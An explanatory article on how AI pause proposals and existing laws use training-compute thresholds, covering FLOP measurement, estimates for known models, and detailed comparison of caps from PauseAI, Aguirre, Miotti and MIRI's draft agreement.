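# Training-compute caps in proposals to pause AI development

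## Training compute and how it is measured

Under proposals to pause AI development, governments would use laws or treaties to stop companies and states from building AI systems beyond some level of power, usually until researchers know how to make such systems safe. Each proposal has to say exactly which activities would stop, because "AI development" includes a student's homework, a hospital's software for reading scans and the next version of ChatGPT, and hardly anyone wants to ban all three. The limit must be one that a company can check before it starts work and that an inspector can verify without relying on the company's word.

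Many proposals cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 operations. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for that number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce international AI agreements, lists eight proposals, four of which name a figure. The lowest ban among those four starts at 10^24 operations and the highest at 10^27, a thousandfold difference. Whether a given model falls above or below a threshold depends on what the count includes and how well anyone can measure it.

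### Totals and speeds

Computers store most numbers with a fractional part in floating-point form, as a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give the example of 12.345, which becomes 12345 × 10^-3. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most AI training today consists of an enormous number of these operations.

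FLOP is a total number of operations, while FLOP per second is a speed, which describes a chip or a data centre rather than a model. Pistillo and colleagues liken the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the speedometer reading. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations per second, does 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

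Some pause proposals cap both the total compute used in a training run, measured in FLOP, and the speed of computing clusters, measured in FLOP per second. Two of the four proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters above a certain speed, 10^19 FLOP per second in one case and 10^20 in the other. The speed cap limits how quickly a cluster could reach that total. At full speed, a cluster running at 10^20 FLOP per second would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, while one running at 10^19 would need more than three years.

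10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and many documents write it as 1e25. Each increase of one in the exponent (the small raised number) is a tenfold increase, called an order of magnitude. Exponents are easy to misread because 10^24 and 10^25 look almost the same, but a developer who has used 10^24 FLOP under a cap of 10^25 has used only a tenth of the limit.

Even counting single operations depends on a convention. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction. Epoch AI is a nonprofit that tracks the growth of AI and keeps a public database of models. Its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that instruction as two FLOP, to match the way manufacturers quote chip speeds, but some measuring software counts it as one. A treaty that didn't specify which count to use would leave its cap ambiguous by a factor of two.

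### Pre-training, post-training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement, and training adjusts those numbers. For a language model, the first and usually largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. After each batch of text, training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the prediction errors. In this way the model learns general patterns of language and a great deal of knowledge.

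Post-training is any further training the developer does on the pre-trained model. It includes fine-tuning, which is training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed. In 2024, before developers began to use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. There is disagreement over whether a cap should count post-training. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, while the preamble to the EU's AI Act counts it.

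Inference is running the finished model to get answers. It does not change the model's parameters, so it adds nothing to training compute, although a company with many users may do a vast amount of it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the compute thresholds in existing law apply only to training compute.

### The formula

A developer who knows its own hardware can get the total from four quantities:

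training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved × time

Several pause proposals use the NVIDIA H100 chip as their unit of computing capacity. Each H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so a cluster of 10,000 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^18. If a training run on that cluster achieves 35% of the peak, or about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and lasts 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), it uses about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

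A developer can read the number of chips and the training time from its logs. The peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but it depends on the number format. Epoch AI's averages for chips in use in 2021 show 16-bit arithmetic running more than five times as fast as the more precise 32-bit arithmetic. The H100's figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit arithmetic.

The share of peak speed that chips achieve, called utilisation, is harder to estimate. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and few workloads divide neatly enough to keep every part of a chip busy. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models. The published values it collects include 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and it mentions reports of up to 62% for the software that Google used to spread LaMDA's training over many chips.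 *Estimation*, the newer documentation of Epoch AI's database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. Epoch AI sees only a slight upward trend among the 22 models for which it has figures.

Utilisation can run well above that range, though. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the EU's version of the formula to each training stage, using utilisation measured on the smaller of its two main models. Utilisation reached 85% in a stage that trained on long sequences of text and 56% in a reinforcement-learning stage. The total for the larger model was 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming a flat 30%. The difference doesn't matter for this model, which was far below any legal threshold, but the choice of assumption would determine whether a run planned to land just under a cap was legal.

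Heim and Koessler note that no standard method of measurement exists, and they think the details are not critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year anyway. That reasoning is more suitable for a threshold that triggers paperwork than for a ban. An inspector can avoid the problem by assuming the chips ran at full speed, since no run can exceed their peak. MIRI seems to do this when it estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is true only at 100% utilisation. At 35%, the same chips would take nearly six years. For the larger *Thomson* model, the full-speed assumption gives 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, around one and a half times the real figure. A party with access to the chips and the logs can therefore bound the total quite tightly, and the remaining error is small compared with the factors of ten between proposed caps.

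### How outsiders estimate the figure

Most leading developers do not publish their training compute. Outsiders then work backwards from whatever they have.

If the developer has disclosed the model's size and the amount of training text, the best method is to count operations directly. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six FLOP per parameter per token:

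training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies this rule to a dozen small models. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those.

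The rule is an approximation. In Epoch AI's worked example of the original Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, a layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. Multiplying six by the model's 213 million parameters and its 7.5 billion training tokens gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. This is about 40% too high, mostly because the model's word tables hold many parameters but involve no arithmetic. An error of that size hardly matters for compute caps.

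When a model's size is unknown, estimators use the hardware formula, taking the number of chips and the training duration from press reports or executives' remarks. Sometimes the only evidence is the training cost. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, based on Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train.

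The last resort is to infer compute from test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of an undisclosed model. It takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the true value for each known model in turn and predicting it. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24 and the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, so the method wrongly placed the model above the EU's 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend heavily on extra computation at inference. The method also overestimates compute for newer models, because better algorithms let them get higher scores from the same compute.

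### Where known models stand

The estimates below span about four orders of magnitude.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.4 × 10^22 | *UberWeb*, parameters and tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | *UberWeb*, parameters and tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3 × 10^24 | pre-training of the base model for DeepSeek-R1 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, reported hardware and duration |
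| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, parameters and tokens |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Epoch AI, low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, speculative, by comparison with similar models |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, training time on 100,000 H100s |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |

Llama 3.1's compute figure is more reliable than GPT-4's, because it rests on numbers that Meta published, while GPT-4's rests on second-hand reports. Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of its "speculative" grade, which means the true value may be higher or lower by a factor of 31. Taken at face value, that gives a range of about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which is nearly useless for enforcement. However, the grade reflects the least certain of three recorded values (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more accurate than the grade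 suggests. Epoch AI's separate list of large models calls it only "low-precision".

The training compute reported for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, depends on what is counted. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, so Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the two as one model. MIRI estimates R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Whether counted together or separately, both models are a little above MIRI's proposed cap and well below the EU's threshold.

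Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but apart from commentators' guesses, no public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI also estimated that frontier training compute had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months.

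Little public information is available about the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, it disclosed only that training had used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site, according to Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến*. NVIDIA's CEO gave the type of chip in a post that Soha interprets as meaning 100,000 *systems* of 72 GPUs each. That would make the total 72 times larger, but OpenAI's own wording makes this interpretation very unlikely. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that training took 90 to 120 days but gives no source. For 100,000 chips of that generation running for that long at 30% to 60% utilisation, the formula gives about 5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. This range should not be treated as an estimate, because the inputs are unreliable and the calculation assumes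 that every chip worked only on this model throughout. The range also includes 10^27 FLOP, so it doesn't show whether Astra would have exceeded a cap at that level.

Better data on chips will not necessarily show how much compute a developer used to train a particular model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers, but its totals combine research, training and inference. Outsiders cannot tell how a company divides its chips among its models unless they have the right to inspect its chip use.

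### What more compute buys

The case for counting compute begins with scaling laws, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented in 2020. During pre-training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a 25% chance has a loss of 1.39 on it, and one that gives it 50% has a loss of 0.69. If the training method and the quality of the data stay fixed, the loss falls smoothly and predictably as compute rises, so a company can run small experiments and forecast the loss of a model many times larger. The forecast fails when the method or the data improve, which happens every year. Nobody can tell from a loss of, say, 1.8 whether the model can write working malware or do an AI researcher's job. But lower loss tends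 to go with better scores on tests of skill, and Heim and Koessler rely on that link when they call training compute an indicator of capability and risk. MIRI considers the link only a rough one, because someone still has to connect the loss to a benchmark and the benchmark to real work. MIRI says nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, and its cap of 10^24 FLOP is a gamble that the number is higher.

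## What pause proposals forbid, and how that differs from existing law

The first pause proposal to get wide attention was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published in March 2023. It asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter gave no compute figure and mentioned computing power only as something that new regulators should track. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier and had declined to publish its size or training compute. A lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess, before training its next model, whether that model would be better than GPT-4, and on which tests.

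Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the letter asked for too little and didn't sign it. In an article for TIME a week later, he called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use to train an AI system. He wanted the ceiling to come down as training methods became more efficient, but he did not say where it should start. The draft treaty that accompanies his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives figures in Article IV. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP are free of any oversight. Runs above 10^24 FLOP need a special exemption, which an executive council can grant by a two-thirds vote for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

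### From "more powerful than GPT-4" to 10^24

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets out the cap in draft treaty articles. Andrea Miotti was then at Conjecture, an AI company, and the draft first appeared with Akash Wasil as co-author. States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the "Moratorium Threshold", and regulate those above 10^21, the "Danger Threshold". A developer working between the two thresholds would have to show that it was following safeguards such as third-party audits, information security and forecasts of dangerous capabilities. The second article gives both figures without deriving them.

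The moratorium level falls between the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token it took about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP and would have been legal. GPT-4 took about 20 times the limit. OpenAI had already trained it, but the ban would still have applied, because Miotti's ban covers deployment, transfer, possession and use as well as development. Today the same wording would make it illegal to keep a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. The danger level is much lower. One H100 working at 35% of its peak speed passes 10^21 FLOP in about 33 days, so many university projects would come under regulation.

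Miotti's proposed treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute. A lab that reached human-level AI with 10^23 FLOP would still break the treaty. The compute figure is therefore a proxy, in Miotti's term, for a ban on capability.

The draft defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but labs now do most of their training arithmetic in 16-bit or shorter formats. On a literal reading, a modern run could therefore go far past 10^24 operations with only a small fraction of them counting. A conversion rule for the shorter formats would easily fix this, but without one, a government that wanted to cheat could exploit the gap.

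ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti went on to lead, kept the combination of bans in *A Narrow Path* (2024). Its plan prohibits superintelligence by name, adds a licensing system for powerful models, and limits compute as a proxy for capability.

### PauseAI's three tests

PauseAI, a movement of volunteers that a nonprofit coordinates, took the open letter's phrase and tried to define it. PauseAI (2024) would let developers train general AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" only if their safety could be guaranteed. A system counts as more powerful if it meets any one of three conditions:

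- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- people expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

The proposal does not say who does the expecting.

The three tests can give different results. GPT-4 itself is probably over the FLOP limit, although the tests are meant to catch only models more powerful than GPT-4. The parameter test also catches some models that used rather little compute. For example, a mixture of experts that has 1.1 trillion parameters, uses a thirtieth of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is a third of PauseAI's limit, but the model would still be forbidden. For an advocate the overlap is an advantage, since a developer has to stay within all three limits. But an inspector can check only the parameters and the compute against a developer's plans, because the capability test depends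 on a forecast.

A separate clause would require an international agency to approve new training runs above a certain size, and the proposal suggests one billion parameters. That is about the size of Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model in the earlier table, so nearly every new language model would need approval. PauseAI's *FAQ* says that almost all existing AI would stay legal. This is fair if one counts systems such as image classifiers and recommendation systems. It is also true of existing chatbots in the sense that PauseAI's compute limit applies to new training and, unlike Miotti's, does not cover models that people already have.

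PauseAI (2025), a version dated 4 February, dropped the comparison with GPT-4 and called for a temporary pause on "the most powerful general AI systems". It kept the parameter and FLOP figures but changed the third test to an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, so the new test in effect replaced GPT-4's name with its exam result. A score is easier to check than a comparison with GPT-4, but a developer can deliberately lower a score much more easily than it can hide a hundred thousand chips.

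The 10^25 figure thus stood unchanged until at least February 2025. The April 2026 version also covers what happens after someone has built a superhuman system and shown it to be safe. Under PauseAI (2026), a large enough coalition of opposing countries could veto the system's deployment and object to the instructions or values its builders had given it.

In its campaigning, PauseAI asks more simply for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, ultimately under a binding treaty. It chose that demand partly because it is simple enough to organise a movement around. Stop the AI Race, the group behind a July 2026 march of about 400 people past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, similarly makes a single demand. According to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026), it wants every major lab's chief executive to publicly commit to pausing "frontier model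 development" if every other major lab credibly does the same. Frontier models are the most capable of their time, and the demand sets no compute level for them.

By its fourth demonstration, the group had shifted its demands from companies to governments. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* reports that marchers in some twenty cities wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. Negotiators would then have to define superintelligence in terms an inspector can measure, a problem Miotti and PauseAI had already faced.

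### Capping the speed at which a model runs

The Future of Life Institute's letter did not specify a compute limit. The institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, later proposed limits of 10^27 FLOP on training and 10^20 FLOP per second on inference in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The essay's *Appendixes* describe how a government might introduce these limits. The US executive branch would first ask companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP in a federal database. The United States, China and any other countries that host advanced chip-making would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency to oversee it.

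Aguirre's plan is unusual in limiting inference. The limit is meant to stop anyone from running a single AI system faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, however little compute its training took. It is harder to apply than a limit on training. Aguirre's strict accounting traces which computations could have influenced a given output, so conversations with thousands of unrelated users should not count as one system. His shortcut uses the speed of the whole cluster that runs the model. A company serving millions of customers from one site might therefore exceed the limit under the shortcut but not under the strict method.

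Below the compute limits, Aguirre's rules depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in one of the three may need a safety case before release. A system strong in all three, which he calls AGI (artificial general intelligence), needs government approval of its safety plan before training starts. His plan prohibits only systems above the limits, so it would allow an AGI trained with less than 10^27 FLOP if its developer could guarantee that the risk of major harm stayed below a fixed level. Miotti would ban such a system outright.

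The plan's third use of compute is in liability law. Companies would be strictly liable for harm done by advanced systems, meaning they would pay damages even if nobody could prove carelessness. Developers whose compute stayed under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps could return to the ordinary fault-based rules.

Aguirre also expects some of the enforcement to be built into chips. The main essay of *Keep the Future Human* describes hardware that detects its location, connects only to approved chips, or switches itself off after a licensed amount of training or inference. Clusters faster than 10^18 FLOP per second, about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep running.

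*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) presents a plan built around controls of that kind, called the Compute Pause Button. Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI is a coauthor. The plan combines limits built into chips with tracking of chips from factory to user, export controls and production quotas. The paper rejects other triggers, such as memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, as too complicated and variable for a pause to depend on. It does not commit to specific thresholds, but cites 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second as figures common in other proposals. Both figures also appear in legislation, where they have a different effect.

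The table compares the proposals so far with the draft in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

| Author | Date | Level | What is forbidden | How the level may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter | March 2023 | "More powerful than GPT-4" | Training, for at least six months | No provision |
| Yudkowsky, in TIME | March 2023 | A ceiling, no figure | Training above it, by anyone | Downwards, as training becomes more efficient |
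| Miotti | November 2023 | 10^24 FLOP; regulation from 10^21 | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a system above it | States review it at least yearly; an international agency adjusts it and may lift it |
| PauseAI | October 2024, February 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^12 parameters, or a capability test | Training, unless safety can be guaranteed | No procedure given |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 2025 | 10^27 FLOP for training; 10^20 FLOP per second for inference | Training or deployment above either level | An international agency lowers it as algorithms improve, or raises it if that is safe |
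| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP per second, as examples | Training above whatever level governments choose | An expert panel revises it, with capability tests as a guide |
| MIRI | 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; monitoring from 10^22 | Training above it | A technical body updates it; its head can make emergency changes for up to thirty days |

### Why the levels are so far apart

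At 35% of peak speed, the 100,000 H100s that trained Grok 3 would reach 10^24 FLOP in eight hours, 10^25 in a little over three days, and 10^27 in eleven months.

The proposals' dates explain little of the gap between the lowest and highest caps. Aguirre's cap is higher than the one Miotti proposed in 2023, which is consistent with how fast the largest training runs were growing. But MIRI, writing in the same year as Aguirre, chose the same level as Miotti.

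The caps probably differ because they serve different purposes. PauseAI and Aguirre put the line close to the frontier, to stop the next step up. No model that Epoch AI had listed by 2025 exceeded 10^27 FLOP, so a government could have adopted Aguirre's training limit without taking any known product off the market. Miotti and MIRI put the line far below models that already exist. MIRI does not think those models are dangerous in the relevant sense, but as a safety margin it sets its cap below the compute of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A training run at MIRI's cap would cost only around a million dollars. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, so a lower cap stays effective for longer.

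The level of each cap also depends on what else the plan contains. Aguirre can set a high cap because his plan requires licensing and safety cases for systems below it and imposes strict liability on them. If those measures failed, the cap alone would still allow a model trained with twice the compute of Grok 4.

A lower cap is harder to enforce. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors could largely ignore a cluster of 10,000 H100s, which would need over three years at full speed to reach the limit. The same cluster reaches 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, so inspectors enforcing a cap at that level would have to find and monitor much smaller installations, of which there are far more. Countries that sign would also have to give up more under the lower cap. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than 10^24 FLOP, so China would have to forgo new models on the scale of one it already has.

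No one proposing a cap can calculate how much training compute is dangerous, so they disagree mostly about which mistake would be worse. If the cap is too high, someone may legally train the system that the treaty exists to prevent. If it is too low, the world gives up useful models with no gain in safety, and fewer governments will sign.

### The same numbers in existing law

The figures in existing laws, such as 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are reporting thresholds, not caps. A developer who crosses one must then do things such as notify a regulator, test the model or publish a safety plan, but may continue training. Even specialists blur the distinction. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10^25 FLOP as "an initial ceiling" but then say that crossing it would trigger higher scrutiny, which makes it a reporting threshold.

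The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A developer can argue that its model does not pose such risks despite exceeding the threshold, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

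The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model because of the company's breaches or the risk the model poses, but not because of a high FLOP count alone. As Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can also change the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold without putting a new law through the full Parliament. Several pause proposals call for a similarly quick procedure for revising their caps.

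In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to tell the federal government about their training plans, security and safety test results. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because officials feared that much smaller models of this kind could be dangerous. The order also covered owners of computing clusters faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, the figure that Aguirre later used for inference. It did not require anyone to get permission. Miotti's draft, which appeared only weeks later, proposed a ban starting at a hundredth of the order's main reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and *Beyond Training* lists the EU's threshold as in force and the American one as revoked.

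Two states have since passed laws with the same threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications toward the total, which settles one of the counting disputes described earlier. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law requires developers to get approval before training.

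Existing law would let a company train a new model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used for Llama 3.1 405B, but some pause proposals would forbid it. In the EU, the company would have to notify the Commission and do the required testing, and could then sell the model. The run would fall below the thresholds in California and New York. Aguirre would require the company to register the run and meet the standards for the model's abilities. PauseAI would forbid the run unless its safety could be guaranteed. MIRI and Miotti would forbid it, and under Miotti's proposal, if the weights got out, everyone who downloaded them would also be breaking the law.

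A cap needs stronger enforcement than a reporting threshold does. A reporting law can rely largely on companies to count their own compute, because a model reported late or inaccurately was still legal to train. The EU's two-week notice period suits that purpose. In two weeks, a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 35% of peak speed does about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so under a cap of 10^25 with the same notice period, a run could reach several times the limit before the regulator heard about it. Inspectors would have to know about the run in advance or be able to stop it while it was under way. Miotti therefore asks each state to develop and test emergency plans that could halt a run before it crosses the limit or immediately after.

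### Letting training continue under audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a middle course between the two. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let developers train above a compute threshold if they accepted audits of their models, their security and how they run their companies. Government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause. Existential Risk Observatory, the nonprofit behind the proposal, writes in *New AI safety treaty paper out* that the institutes would do so if they found that the risks, including loss of control over an AI system, had become unacceptable.

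The exact threshold matters much less if crossing it triggers an audit instead of a ban. If the threshold is somewhat too low, some harmless models are audited, but nobody has to give up a useful technology because of a guess about where danger begins. Governments that would never sign a ban at 10^24 FLOP might well sign a treaty like this. The EU already requires the evaluation of large models, so part of the system exists.

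More then depends on the institutes and their tests, though. Al Ramiah and colleagues object to using such tests to trigger a pause, because evaluators can look only for the dangers they have thought of. A safety institute would have to recognise an unfamiliar danger in time, convince its own government that the evidence was good enough, and stop a company that might already have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the training run. Under a cap, governments decide to block a run before the company spends that money.

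## A compute cap in detail: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

MIRI has written the most detailed version of a cap that blocks training runs in advance. Its Technical Governance Team released the draft on 18 November 2025, with fifteen articles and commentary on most of them. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its executive council. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day. Other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, repeats the compute figures, although the full report says that all its numbers are guesses that need more study.

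### The levels and the definitions

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring during the run |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, unless the technical body grants an exception |

Unlike Miotti's draft, MIRI's would let people go on using any model that existed before the agreement, whatever its training compute.

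MIRI defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, whether by the usual gradient-based methods (which adjust each parameter in the direction that reduces the error) or by any other kind of search or learning. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, where a model learns by competing against versions of itself. A company couldn't avoid the cap by calling its work fine-tuning or by inventing an unusual training method.

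The draft's definition of FLOP closes the gap left by Miotti's 32-bit definition. A developer counts both the operations it performed and the number of 16-bit operations they are equivalent to, and the higher figure applies. Each 8-bit operation therefore counts in full, despite its lower precision. A 32-bit operation would presumably count as two, because the draft weights chip speeds by the number of bits. The draft also counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations when it rates chips, which would settle the factor-of-two ambiguity if the same convention applied to training totals.

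The draft also defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, and no proof of intent is needed. Exceeding the limits could therefore lead to the measures MIRI lists against a party trying to build it, which include trade restrictions, visa bans and, in extreme cases, targeted cyber or military attacks.

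The technical body may make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director-general considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. If Anyone Builds It required a two-thirds vote for exceptions, but in the November version they take effect unless the United States or China objects. Large models with a narrow purpose would be hard to judge. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP on medical literature might be a diagnostic tool or a general model with extensive medical knowledge, and the draft leaves that decision to the director-general.

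### The 16-chip rule

Because inspectors can find and count chips but can't directly observe the computation they perform, the draft requires any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that its government has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

The size of 16 follows from the training limits. Using the H100's 16-bit speed:

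16 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 63.2 million seconds, or about 730 days

These times assume that the chips run at full speed. MIRI gets the same figures by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed, and 50% utilisation, which halves it. This makes the estimate less of a worst case than it looks. A skilled cheat who kept the chips at 85% of their 8-bit peak, the highest utilisation that *Thomson* measured in any stage of its training, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 430 days.

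MIRI accepts that people could use undeclared chips to pass 10^22 FLOP. It considers models trained with that much compute harmless with mid-2025 algorithms. The rule is meant to make reaching 10^24 FLOP impractically slow, and a wait of well over a year probably does that. But the same chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so the rule protects that limit much less well.

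Operators could also avoid the rule by linking small clusters, so the draft counts separate machines as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would therefore need a declared facility. The draft also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the total on 16 H100s), even if its chips are slow, because spare memory would make it easier to spread an illegal run over several sites.

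Governments would have 120 days to find all such clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until someone certified its destruction. Owners would keep their property, and large data centres could stay where they were. But someone with 50 chips, for example, might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

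Smaller clusters are harder to find. MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. It is unsure about 1,000 and says clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. In its post on the thresholds, MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher, who co-wrote the draft, had wanted an even lower threshold. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) described a version of the treaty that set it at eight H100-equivalents. The November draft raised it to 16 but allows for a return to eight.

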